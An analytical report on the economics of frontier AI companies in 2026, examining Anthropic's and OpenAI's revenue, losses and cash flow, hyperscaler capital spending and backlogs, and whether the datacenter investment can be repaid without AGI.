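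Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, about the same rate as in the last quarter of 2025, though from a much larger base. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Each extra dollar of compute came with $1.25 of extra revenue, down from $3.15 the quarter before.

Anthropic attributes the fall in revenue per dollar mainly to the $5.0 billion of capacity it rented at short notice. If it rented none this way in the second quarter, this capacity would have to cost about 50% more than long-term capacity to explain the whole fall. A premium that large is possible during a shortage, but Anthropic has not published the price difference.

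Lower prices explain less of the slowdown. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz suggests other causes, including stronger competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models and a seasonal dip in use.

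Anthropic still made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter but above the 11% the press reported before the filing. This measure leaves out pay in shares and the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The donations are unusual, but pay in shares is a regular cost that existing shareholders bear, so investors should not ignore it.

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, about three times its revenue. About $94.3 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. For example, if an investor lends Anthropic $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion, and the share price triples, the note is then worth $3 billion. Anthropic must record the $2 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

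The investor holding the notes records a gain that matches the company's loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic stock. The company's losses on the notes stop once the notes become shares, and they are almost no help in judging whether customers pay more for AI than it costs to provide.

Cash flow is a clearer measure. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Tully expects that spending to rise because Anthropic has begun buying chips for some datacenters instead of renting everything.

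Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. According to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%. The five largest together supplied about 25% over those nine months and 21% in the third quarter.

More than 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each over the year to September, and they account for 74% of its revenue. About 40 million smaller customers account for the rest. Customers that the company had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then.

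### OpenAI's results

Press reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss range from less than $10 billion to more than $60 billion. Most of the numbers are correct but measure different things.

| Figure, $ billion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | Cash that OpenAI used up |
| 9 | Loss that OpenAI forecast during 2025 |
| 20.9 | Operating loss: revenue minus the costs of running the business |
| 38.5 | Net loss attributable to OpenAI itself |
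| 60.4 | Total net loss, including the part attributable to other owners |

Fortune (2025) reported the forecast, which was based on sales of $13 billion and spending of $22 billion. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) reports the cash figure, citing the Financial Times. The other three figures come from audited accounts that the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

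Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, focused on the $38.5 billion loss in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* attributes the difference between that figure and $60.4 billion to how the accounts divide the loss among owners. A non-cash charge of about $41.6 billion accounts for most of the gap between the operating loss and the total loss. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, links this charge to OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

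OpenAI's operating loss, the best guide to the business, rose from $8.7 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or 2.4 times, while revenue rose 3.5 times. The company lost $2.35 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025. Zitron's "nearly 8X" is accurate for the net loss but greatly overstates how fast the operating loss grew. His evidence still supports his main point, because OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development alone, well above its revenue.

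| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Adjusted operating loss, $ billion | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 5.7 | 7.0 | $1.22 |
| April–June | 6.7 | 10.1 | $1.50 |
| July–September | 10.0 | 10.9 | $1.09 |

The first-quarter results come from a separate PitchBook note (2026), and the later ones from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Even on the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost about $28 billion over the nine months, more than its operating loss for all of 2025. The adjusted figures also leave out share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including it, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue.

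OpenAI's third-quarter growth came from new models, price cuts and a push to sell AI agents to businesses. Its president, Greg Brockman, said business sales doubled in the quarter and now make up more than half of revenue. Advertising in ChatGPT, which began in February, was bringing in about $1 billion a year by August (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

In investor documents from 2025, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a profit by 2030. According to Blake, more recent internal projections show the company using up about $278 billion of cash from 2026 through 2030. Unless investors and lenders supply most of that money, OpenAI will have to cut its plans.

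### The hyperscalers' AI services

Hyperscalers publish much less about their AI sales. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI business had passed $37 billion of annualized revenue by July 2026. Amazon's cloud division grew 28% in the first quarter, but that figure includes ordinary services such as storage and web hosting.

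Some of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft does not say how much of the $37 billion comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't work out how much its other customers pay for AI.

Total cash flow is rising too slowly to cover the spending. Using analysts' forecasts, Murugaboopathy and Dogra calculate that the five hyperscalers will generate about $340 billion more cash from operations in 2027 than in 2025, while their capital expenditure will be $534 billion higher. Oracle is in the weakest position. In its last fiscal year, it spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure and generated $32 billion of cash from operations.

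These comparisons cannot show that the investment is failing. A datacenter built in 2027 earns most of its revenue in later years, so a fast-growing business can have poor cash flow even if every project succeeds.

### Revenue against the forecasts

The optimists' best evidence is that most forecasters badly underestimated AI revenue. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, by Todd's count.

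The two companies' revenue for the whole third quarter also comes to more than $90 billion at an annual rate, so the result does not depend on choosing an unusually good month. The counting method matters more, because Anthropic's total includes money it passes on to cloud providers. If that share were large enough, the forecast might have been roughly right by OpenAI's method, but Anthropic does not publish the figures needed to check.

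OpenAI also beat its own forecast. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that its 2025 revenue was about $3 billion above its $10 billion target. But it spent far more than planned to get there, and a company that overspends to beat its sales target may be further from repaying its investors than if it had missed the target.

Sceptics can reply that fast growth from a small base is weak evidence of fast growth from a large one. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. To get there from its third-quarter rate of nearly $70 billion a year, Anthropic would have to grow 50% to 60% a year for about four years, which is far slower than its growth in 2026 but from a larger base.

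Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, unlike superforecasters and most AI experts. The leaders' optimism matters because they sign the compute contracts. The forecasting record is good evidence that demand for AI was real, but it gives much less support to contracts that assume growth will continue into the 2030s.

### Can a model earn back what it cost to train?

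A developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Dario Amodei explained how in a 2025 interview, using round numbers:

1. In the first year, a company spends $100 million to train a model.
2. In the second year, that model earns $200 million, but the company spends $1 billion to train its successor. Its accounts show a loss of $800 million.
3. In the third year, the successor earns $2 billion and the company spends $10 billion on the next model. The loss is now $8 billion.

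Each OpenAI model has earned twice what it cost, and the company could become profitable by letting training costs level off. On this view, its losses are an investment in the next model.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, examined whether OpenAI made money on GPT-5. They estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion during the roughly four months when GPT-5 was its leading model, and that running its models cost a little over $3 billion. Staff, marketing and other operating costs came to slightly more than the remainder. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Even without salaries or marketing costs, GPT-5 would not have earned back that sum before newer models replaced it.

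The estimate is rough because OpenAI does not publish costs for each model. Research for GPT-5 also helped to build later models, so counting all of that research cost against GPT-5 makes the loss look larger. At the same monthly profit, a model used for a year instead of four months could easily recover its costs. Epoch AI's researchers therefore treated the loss as evidence about one short-lived model, and thought AI developers could still become profitable.

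Anthropic's 2026 accounts provide stronger support for the optimists. Over nine months, its sales covered the cost of running current models and training new ones, and left an adjusted operating profit of about $4 billion. That is more than Amodei's argument requires, which is only that each model eventually earn back the cost of its own training.

Sceptics respond that training costs never level off. If a developer stops training, customers move to a competitor with a better model, so the developer has to count training as a running cost for as long as the competition continues. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts both fit this description, except that Anthropic's revenue has recently grown fast enough to cover its training costs.

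The two companies' accounts therefore show that a developer can cover recurring training costs, but they don't show that most will or what happens when growth slows. A direct test would be whether Anthropic could keep its best customers while spending much less on research after its revenue leveled off.

### Shortages and backlogs

Optimists also argue that developers would earn more if they had more computing capacity. Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it probably would not have done if its existing machines were idle.

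However, developers competing to train better models can cause a shortage of compute even if customers don't want to buy more AI, and they can pay for much of that training with investors' money. About three-quarters of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than serving paying customers. To tell how much of the shortage comes from customer demand, outsiders would need to know how often developers turn away paying customers or limit their use. Neither company publishes this.

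The hyperscalers point to their backlogs, which are contracted revenue they have not yet earned. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that its backlog had reached about $625 billion. A provider with signed contracts takes less risk than one that builds without them, and long contracts make it easier to borrow.

But most of the new commitments come from a few developers. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog. In AIStockWire's list of AI computing contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion total. If these developers are relying on demand to grow, the backlogs are not independent evidence that it will.

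OpenAI's backlog is the weaker of the two. Its third-quarter costs were about $20.9 billion, excluding stock compensation. Customers covered less than half of that, so investors have to supply the rest. About 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of those investors: $867 million from the Japanese technology group SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft. That share is too small to explain OpenAI's growth, so the circular flow of money is mainly in OpenAI's payments to its suppliers.

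Anthropic can answer the objection better because its customers already pay for its current compute. But its backlog was only $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra, less than it earned in the quarter just ended. Anthropic offers discounts to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, and the backlog grew by $3.0 billion over the summer, so some customers have begun to commit for longer.

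### Falling prices

Developers keep lowering the price of models at a given level of ability. OpenAI cut its API prices aggressively in 2026, and companies can download models for free from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one of Moonshot's. Sacra also cites Spellbook, a maker of legal software, which moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

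Whether a developer can make up for a price cut by selling more depends heavily on its margin. Suppose it charges $100 for work that costs $15 to run, an 85% margin, as Kahn's figures imply. If it halves the price, it still keeps $35 and can recover its old profit by selling about 2.4 times as much. At PitchBook's estimated margin of 44%, the same work would cost $56 to run. Halving the price would lose $6 on every sale, and selling more would increase the loss unless the cost of running the models also fell.

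So far, growth in use has raised revenue far more than price cuts have lowered it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue would have risen by about $6.0 billion over the summer without lower prices and discounts, which reduced that increase by only a tenth. But developers have also cut the cost of running their models, and the accounts do not separate that saving from the effect of higher sales.

Developers can also charge more for more capable models. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, compared with $4 for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5. A developer can therefore keep its average price from falling by releasing better models than its competitors. This gives it a commercial reason to keep improving its models even if it has no interest in AGI, but continued improvement also keeps training costs high.

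### Do the buyers gain?

AI revenue will last only if customers get more from AI than they pay for it. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026). Sam Altman told CNBC that concern about AI costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Surveys like Bain's measure managers' impressions, though, and many companies were still learning to use the tools.

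Studies of programmers provide more concrete evidence, and they matter most because coding is AI developers' strongest business market. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were not obviously worse.

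More code changes do not necessarily produce more useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and persuade people to use the software, which limits the benefit of writing code faster.

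This is the sceptics' strongest evidence about buyers, because customers pay for the tokens they use whether or not the work leads to a finished product. If companies notice that their AI bills have risen several times faster than their useful output, they could cut their use sharply, and most of Anthropic's contracts would let them.

A 30% gain in finished output could still make AI worth buying, even if activity rises much faster. In a hypothetical case, a programmer costs a company $200,000 a year and uses $20,000 of AI. If the programmer's finished output rises by 30% and the extra is worth as much as the rest, the company gains $60,000 for the $20,000 it spends on AI. It breaks even if the extra output is worth only a third as much.

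Download counts also leave out several benefits. Companies write much of their software for internal use, and they can use AI to fix old code or do the same work with fewer people. Outside programming, Sacra cites the consulting firm PwC, which reported that AI cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. PwC sells such projects, so its example is better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical customer gets.

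Optimists reply that businesses would not keep buying something that did not help them. Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending about ninefold in a year, which would be strange if most were disappointed. The increase is less conclusive than it looks, because many customers had barely started using the tools a year earlier, and some managers require their staff to use AI. The same measure will be a much better test in late 2027, because these customers will already have been spending heavily a year earlier.

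## Can the investment be repaid without AGI?

AI developers' customers are buying far more than they did a year ago, but not yet enough to repay the datacenters. Some observers conclude that only AGI could close the gap. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies have committed too much money to datacenters to turn back.
2. Chatbots, coding tools and other ordinary AI products cannot earn that money back before the chips wear out.
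3. AGI could, because it would do work for which employers now pay tens of trillions of dollars a year.
4. Investors will therefore get their money back only if AGI arrives.

### Three versions of the argument

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (October 2025), Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments that companies were proposing for the next decade. He was referring to plans for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of AI datacenters, which would cost $4 trillion to $10 trillion at about $42 billion per gigawatt. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were concentrating on selling the AI they already had. He thought Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave were spending on a scale that only AGI could explain.

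Cahn also thought AGI was becoming less likely to arrive soon, because GPT-5 had been only a modest improvement and several leading researchers had pushed back their forecasts. Yet ordinary products have since increased the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly sixfold, from about $17 billion when he wrote.

Another version of the argument holds that the hyperscalers would not invest so much unless they expected AGI soon. By the end of 2027 they will own about $1.7 trillion of AI equipment, which must earn some $670 billion a year after running costs to cover depreciation and a 15% return. If AI can help with American work that pays $8.5 trillion a year, and the hyperscalers keep a third of what employers save, employers would have to save about 24% of those salaries for the equipment to earn that much.

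The arithmetic does not support that conclusion. A 24% saving would be an enormous change, but people would still do most of the work. The calculation also assumes that only American employers pay for datacenters that serve the whole world. People who make this argument usually add that cheap open models could catch up and eliminate the profits however capable AI becomes. In that case, AGI would not repay investors either.

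Merchant (2024) argues instead that AGI was a story that took the place of a business plan. He wrote his report, *AI Generated Business*, for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In 2019 Sam Altman told an audience that OpenAI had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He had told investors that the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

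Merchant found that OpenAI tended to emphasize AGI when it needed money. OpenAI published its AGI charter in April 2018, two months after announcing Elon Musk's departure, and put AGI in the headline when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. But it did not mention AGI when it announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, even though it had not yet begun selling ChatGPT subscriptions.

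Merchant's evidence suggests that talk of AGI helped OpenAI raise money, but it does not show that only AGI can repay that money. The AI Now Institute's more recent criticism does not depend on whether the investment is repaid. In testimony to the US Senate in June 2026, West (2026) argued that the industry's incentives concentrate risk in the economy "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts".

### How much of the spending could still be cancelled?

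Most of the spending forecasters expect by 2030 has not happened yet. *高盛测算* (赵颖, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports Goldman Sachs's estimates of AI capex for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX: $633 billion from 2023 to 2025, $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027, and $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030. If about $750 billion of the 2026–2027 spending falls in 2026, the companies will have spent about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2026, roughly a fifth of the 2023–2030 total.

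The companies have already committed to spending part of the remaining $5.1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter found that in March 2026 Alphabet had $332 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for technical infrastructure, and $76 billion of leases that had not begun. Microsoft had $197 billion of such leases, more than twice as much as nine months earlier. Alphabet had also guaranteed more than $70 billion for other companies' construction, which it would have to pay only if those companies could not.

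Goldman's forecast leaves out about $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on the companies' balance sheets. Even if all of them fell due by 2030 and went toward the forecast spending, about $2.1 trillion of that spending would remain uncommitted. The uncommitted amount is probably larger, since some of the leases run for decades.

The first premise therefore holds for 2026 and much of 2027, but not for the whole buildout. The highest break-even estimates, such as Bain's $6 trillion, assume that companies keep expanding. If AI sold poorly, companies could build less, and the revenue they needed would stop rising. They would still lose money on equipment they had already bought.

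### How fast would revenue have to grow?

Goldman's break-even estimate is one of the lowest. It estimates that the six companies would need $465 billion to $476 billion of revenue a year from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15% return on the $1.73 trillion of purchases in 2026 and 2027. Depreciation accounts for $276 billion of this revenue and profit before tax for $164 billion, which leaves only about $34 billion for running costs. If running costs took 40% of revenue, the companies would need more than $700 billion a year.

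*AI有多少收入才不是泡沫？* (钟天, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese brokerage 国金证券 (Sinolink Securities), estimates that the AI industry, treated as a single company, would need nearly $1 trillion a year in revenue around 2030 to cover its accounting costs. The $2 trillion estimate comes from Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025).

The table starts from the $108 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning in the third quarter of 2026. It allows four years of growth for the 2030 estimates and five for 2031. For comparison, Gartner expected the world to spend about $1.4 trillion on software in 2026. Based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational data, American office workers, from managers and programmers to lawyers and clerks, earn roughly $4.5 trillion a year in wages.

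| Estimate | Revenue needed, $ billion a year | Growth needed per year | Compared with world software spending | Compared with US office wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, by 2030 | 476 | 45% | 34% | 11% |
| 国金证券, by 2030 | about 1,000 | 74% | 71% | 22% |
| Bain (2025), by 2030 | 2,000 | 107% | 1.4 times | 44% |
| Bain (2026), by 2031 | 6,000 | 123% | 4.3 times | 1.3 times |

The two developers' combined revenue grew about 440% in the year to the third quarter. If that growth rate halved every year, to 220%, then 110%, their revenue would reach about $1.4 trillion a year by late 2030, well above the two lower estimates but far below Bain's $6 trillion. If revenue instead doubled in the coming year and the growth rate halved each year after that, it would reach about $456 billion, just short of Goldman's figure.

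Recent results make the slower path look plausible. Combined revenue grew 76% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, and OpenAI's sales have reportedly stalled since. To grow 220% in the coming year, combined revenue would have to rise by an average of 34% a quarter.

The starting figure leaves out other sellers of AI, such as Google. From a base of $150 billion, reaching Goldman's estimate would require growth of 33% a year instead of 45%. But Goldman's estimate is of revenue for datacenter owners. If developers rented all the capacity and kept spending 58% of their revenue on compute, they would need sales of about $820 billion, or growth of 66% a year from the original starting figure.

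*The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what hyperscalers have spent since 2024 and what they have earned from AI. By their estimate, AI revenue would have to rise three- to fourfold every year for ten years, starting in 2027, to repay the spending.

That cannot be literally right, because tripling ten times would multiply revenue by about 59,000 and take Microsoft's $37 billion of AI revenue to around twenty times the world's annual economic output. The economists may have meant that revenue must rise to three or four times its present level and stay there. The $1 trillion gap is also not a loss, because much of the equipment has years of use left.

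### Could ordinary AI products earn that much?

If customers want three dollars' worth of work for each dollar they spend, AI would have to do about $1.4 trillion of work a year worldwide to earn Goldman's $476 billion. That is less than a tenth of what American employers alone pay in wages and benefits. To earn Bain's $6 trillion, it would have to do $18 trillion of work, more than the entire American wage bill. AI that earned this much by doing people's jobs would be close to AGI, at least for mental work.

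Bain & Company's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) argues that doing existing jobs more cheaply will not supply most of the money, so AI must also "unlock new sources of growth and value". *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) lists four possible sources of the $4.2 trillion that existing markets would not supply: AI in search, self-driving vehicles and drones, robotics and other AI for physical systems, and new products such as medicines. A self-driving car or a better search engine does not need to do most mental work. Reaching even the highest estimate therefore does not strictly require AGI, although nobody has shown that these four markets could grow that large in five years.

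Current prices support the optimists' case. 赵颖 reports Morgan Stanley's estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity earns its owner about $22.9 billion a year from renting out the chips, or about $30.4 billion from selling access to models. Goldman's target return of 15% requires only $11.6 billion. Rental prices could therefore fall by almost half before the investment missed that target, as long as customers used the capacity. Goldman assumes they will use 60% of it in 2028 and 85% by 2030.

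The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $1.69 trillion of contracted future revenue in mid-2026, 2.5 times as much as a year earlier. That is more than the roughly $1 trillion the three companies need from 2028 to 2030 to earn Goldman's return on their 2026 and 2027 purchases. But much of the contracted revenue comes from a few AI developers that rely on investors' money.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, argues that people can think generative AI is "a big thing" without believing in AGI. He told the Guardian in January 2026 that most of the spending was about changing advertising, search, software and social networks (Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*). He also noted that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year on extraction. The hyperscalers' spending has since passed that figure, and an oil well can produce for much longer than a GPU stays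 competitive.

Competition is a problem for both ordinary AI and AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, expects the industry to resemble airlines, which have high costs, intense competition and small margins. Microsoft, for example, has considered offering the Chinese model DeepSeek in one of its AI agents as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Air travel transformed the world without making airlines very profitable, and AGI could likewise transform it without making its developers very profitable if several of them built it at about the same time. The third premise therefore requires both AGI and customers who cannot easily switch to a cheaper supplier.

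### Could AGI arrive too late for today's investors?

Companies will probably have retired most chips bought in 2026 by 2030 to 2032. Forecasts of AGI cover a much longer period. In March 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2028, and the middle half of forecasts ran from late 2026 to 2031. AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If machines reach that level in 2047, datacenter owners will have replaced today's chips three to five times by then.

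Even an investor who never has to sell needs a larger payoff if it comes later. At a required return of 12%, a payoff in ten years must be 76% larger than one in five. Alphabet could wait for AGI while advertising revenue covers its costs, but a small datacenter company with large debts could not. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Gartner expects more than 80% of the smaller companies that rent out AI computing to stop operating independently.

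AGI also has to arrive at the right company. sergey, in *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, sets out what must happen for investors to profit from it:

- Today's companies build AGI before their investors run out of patience, which he puts at 70%.
- The investor has picked the winner from about five leading developers (20%).
- Humanity survives AGI (80%).
- Money still matters afterward (90%).
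- Governments let the winning company keep enough of the gains (20%).

Multiplying these gives a probability of about 2%. The figures are guesses, and an investor could avoid the second problem by owning all five companies, which raises the probability to 10%. But the winner would then have to earn enough to cover what the investor paid for the other four. The list is more useful than the final number because it separates the chance that AGI arrives from the chance that a particular shareholder gains.

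Cummings, one of the Stanford economists, expects AI to produce "trillions of dollars of profits", but not on the "super-accelerated timeline" that the investments require. As Peck notes, factories took decades to benefit from electricity. AGI might spread faster, since companies could deliver it over existing networks, but customers would still have to test it, reorganize their work around it and decide who was responsible for its mistakes. If that took several years, some of the companies that built AGI could fail in the meantime.

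David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told the Guardian that losses could spread through several debt markets if AGI did not arrive on time. But the debt contracts do not mention AGI. They require borrowers to make payments, which revenue from ordinary AI could cover. Borrowers could still default if AGI arrived on schedule but sold slowly.

### Does the answer depend on how we define AGI?

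If AGI means any AI that earns enough to repay the investment, the argument is true but uninformative, since it means only that investors need very profitable AI to get their money back. The old $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft comes close to this definition. In Goldman's calculation, the six companies would together earn about $130 billion after tax in one year.

Companies have also stretched the term AGI. Merchant gives the example of MavenAGI, a customer support company that OpenAI promoted in 2024. Its product answered questions from other companies' customers, which is useful but far from doing most economically valuable work.

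The argument is informative only if it defines AGI by what a system can do. Goldman's estimate gives no reason to think that AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, is necessary to repay the investment. The argument becomes more plausible as the required revenue rises, and is strongest for Bain's $6 trillion. Cahn's 2025 claim about 250 gigawatts of proposed datacenters is therefore much easier to defend than the same claim about the equipment that companies are buying now.

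### What must managers believe to spend this much?

Wachter and Wachter start with managers' spending on AI and ask how productive those managers must think AI has become for the spending to make sense. Economists call this method revealed preference because it infers what people believe from what they choose.

In their model, the AI sector's output is Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where K is its capital and z is its productivity. Each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before, so companies keep investing until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return. Under these assumptions, the capital they want rises in proportion to z, so if they want 2.7 times as much capital, they must believe productivity has risen by the same factor.

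The calculation goes as follows:

1. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If this just replaced equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.
2. From 2024 to 2027, they spend 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion.
3. Suppose productivity rises by a factor g just before 2024. In the first year, companies spend $155 billion replacing old equipment and 620 × (g − 1) on expansion. In each of the next three years, they spend 0.25 × 620 × g to maintain the larger stock.
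4. The total equals $2,452 billion if g = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7.

The capital stock grows to about $1.67 trillion. Of the spending, $1.05 trillion adds to the stock and $1.4 trillion replaces equipment as it loses value. With a 15% required return and 25% depreciation, the final stock must earn 40% of its value each year, or about $670 billion, the figure used in the argument about hyperscalers' beliefs.

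The required return does not affect the 2.7 because it is the same before and after the jump, so it cancels out. If AI capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25%, the result falls to 2.2. The starting point matters more. Wachter and Wachter treat all of the companies' 2022 spending as AI investment, although it included warehouses and offices. If half of that spending was unrelated to AI and stayed at the same level, the formula gives 4.4. Using the higher October guidance for 2026 barely changes the original result.

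### Results for each company

Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only one left in the market.

| Company | Capex in 2022, $ billion | Capex 2024–2027, $ billion | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times |
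| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7 times |

These figures partly reflect the companies' different histories. Oracle needs the largest increase because it had few datacenters in 2022 and is trying to win customers from bigger rivals. Amazon's figure is low partly because its 2022 spending included a large delivery network. The table shows that Oracle is much less able to absorb disappointing results, but given these histories, it is poor evidence that Oracle's managers are three times as optimistic about AI as Amazon's.

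### What happens after 2027?

Wachter and Wachter then give AI a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030. This produces three scenarios, which they call moderate, transformative and singularity. Nobody has measured these odds, and they chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

| | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further jumps | None | One | Two |
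| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| AI-sector productivity compared with before 2024 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 19.5 times |
| AI sector's share of the economy | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Total GDP growth from AI | 5% | 20% | 58% |
| AI capital | $1.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $12.8 trillion |
| Yearly investment afterward | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |

In this model, the spending from 2024 to 2027 breaks even in all three scenarios, including the one with no further jump. This suggests that AI can repay that spending without another jump, let alone AGI. Dario Amodei has predicted AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter translate into 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year, about 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027. Reaching that output would take roughly three more jumps, one more than in their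 singularity scenario.

But without another jump, companies could not justify continuing to invest at the 2027 rate. Yearly investment in the moderate scenario settles at $441 billion, 60% below the estimate for 2027. Goldman expects investment to average $1.38 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030, which is above even the long-run level in the transformative scenario. AI much like today's may therefore earn enough to repay what companies are investing now, but their plans for the end of the decade depend on AI becoming far more productive.

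The result for 2024 to 2027 also assumes that managers give almost no weight to later jumps until 2028. Real managers may already be building for AI they expect in 2029. In the model, a 50% chance of another jump raises the capital companies want from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion before any improvement occurs. If such expectations explain part of today's spending, AI has improved by less than 2.7 times so far, and some of the current investment needs another jump to be repaid.

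### Why managers could be wrong

The calculation assumes that the companies are not wasting their money, so it cannot show whether they are. If managers spent twice as much by mistake, the formula would give a larger rise in productivity. Telecom executives in the late 1990s also invested as though demand would fill their cables, and applying the same method to their spending would have shown that they expected a boom.

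Competition can make total investment too high even if each manager is sensible. Wachter and Wachter cite work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests as if it might win, so together they spend more than the market can repay. The true productivity gain could also be larger than spending implies if managers are cautious or want to limit supply to keep prices high.

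Evidence from customers is much less encouraging than the investment figures. Storm, in a skeptical working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 80% reported that AI had no measurable effect on their employment or productivity over the past three years. The 2.7 figure measures productivity within the AI sector, not among its customers, so the survey does not directly contradict it, but customers will eventually stop paying for AI that does not help them.

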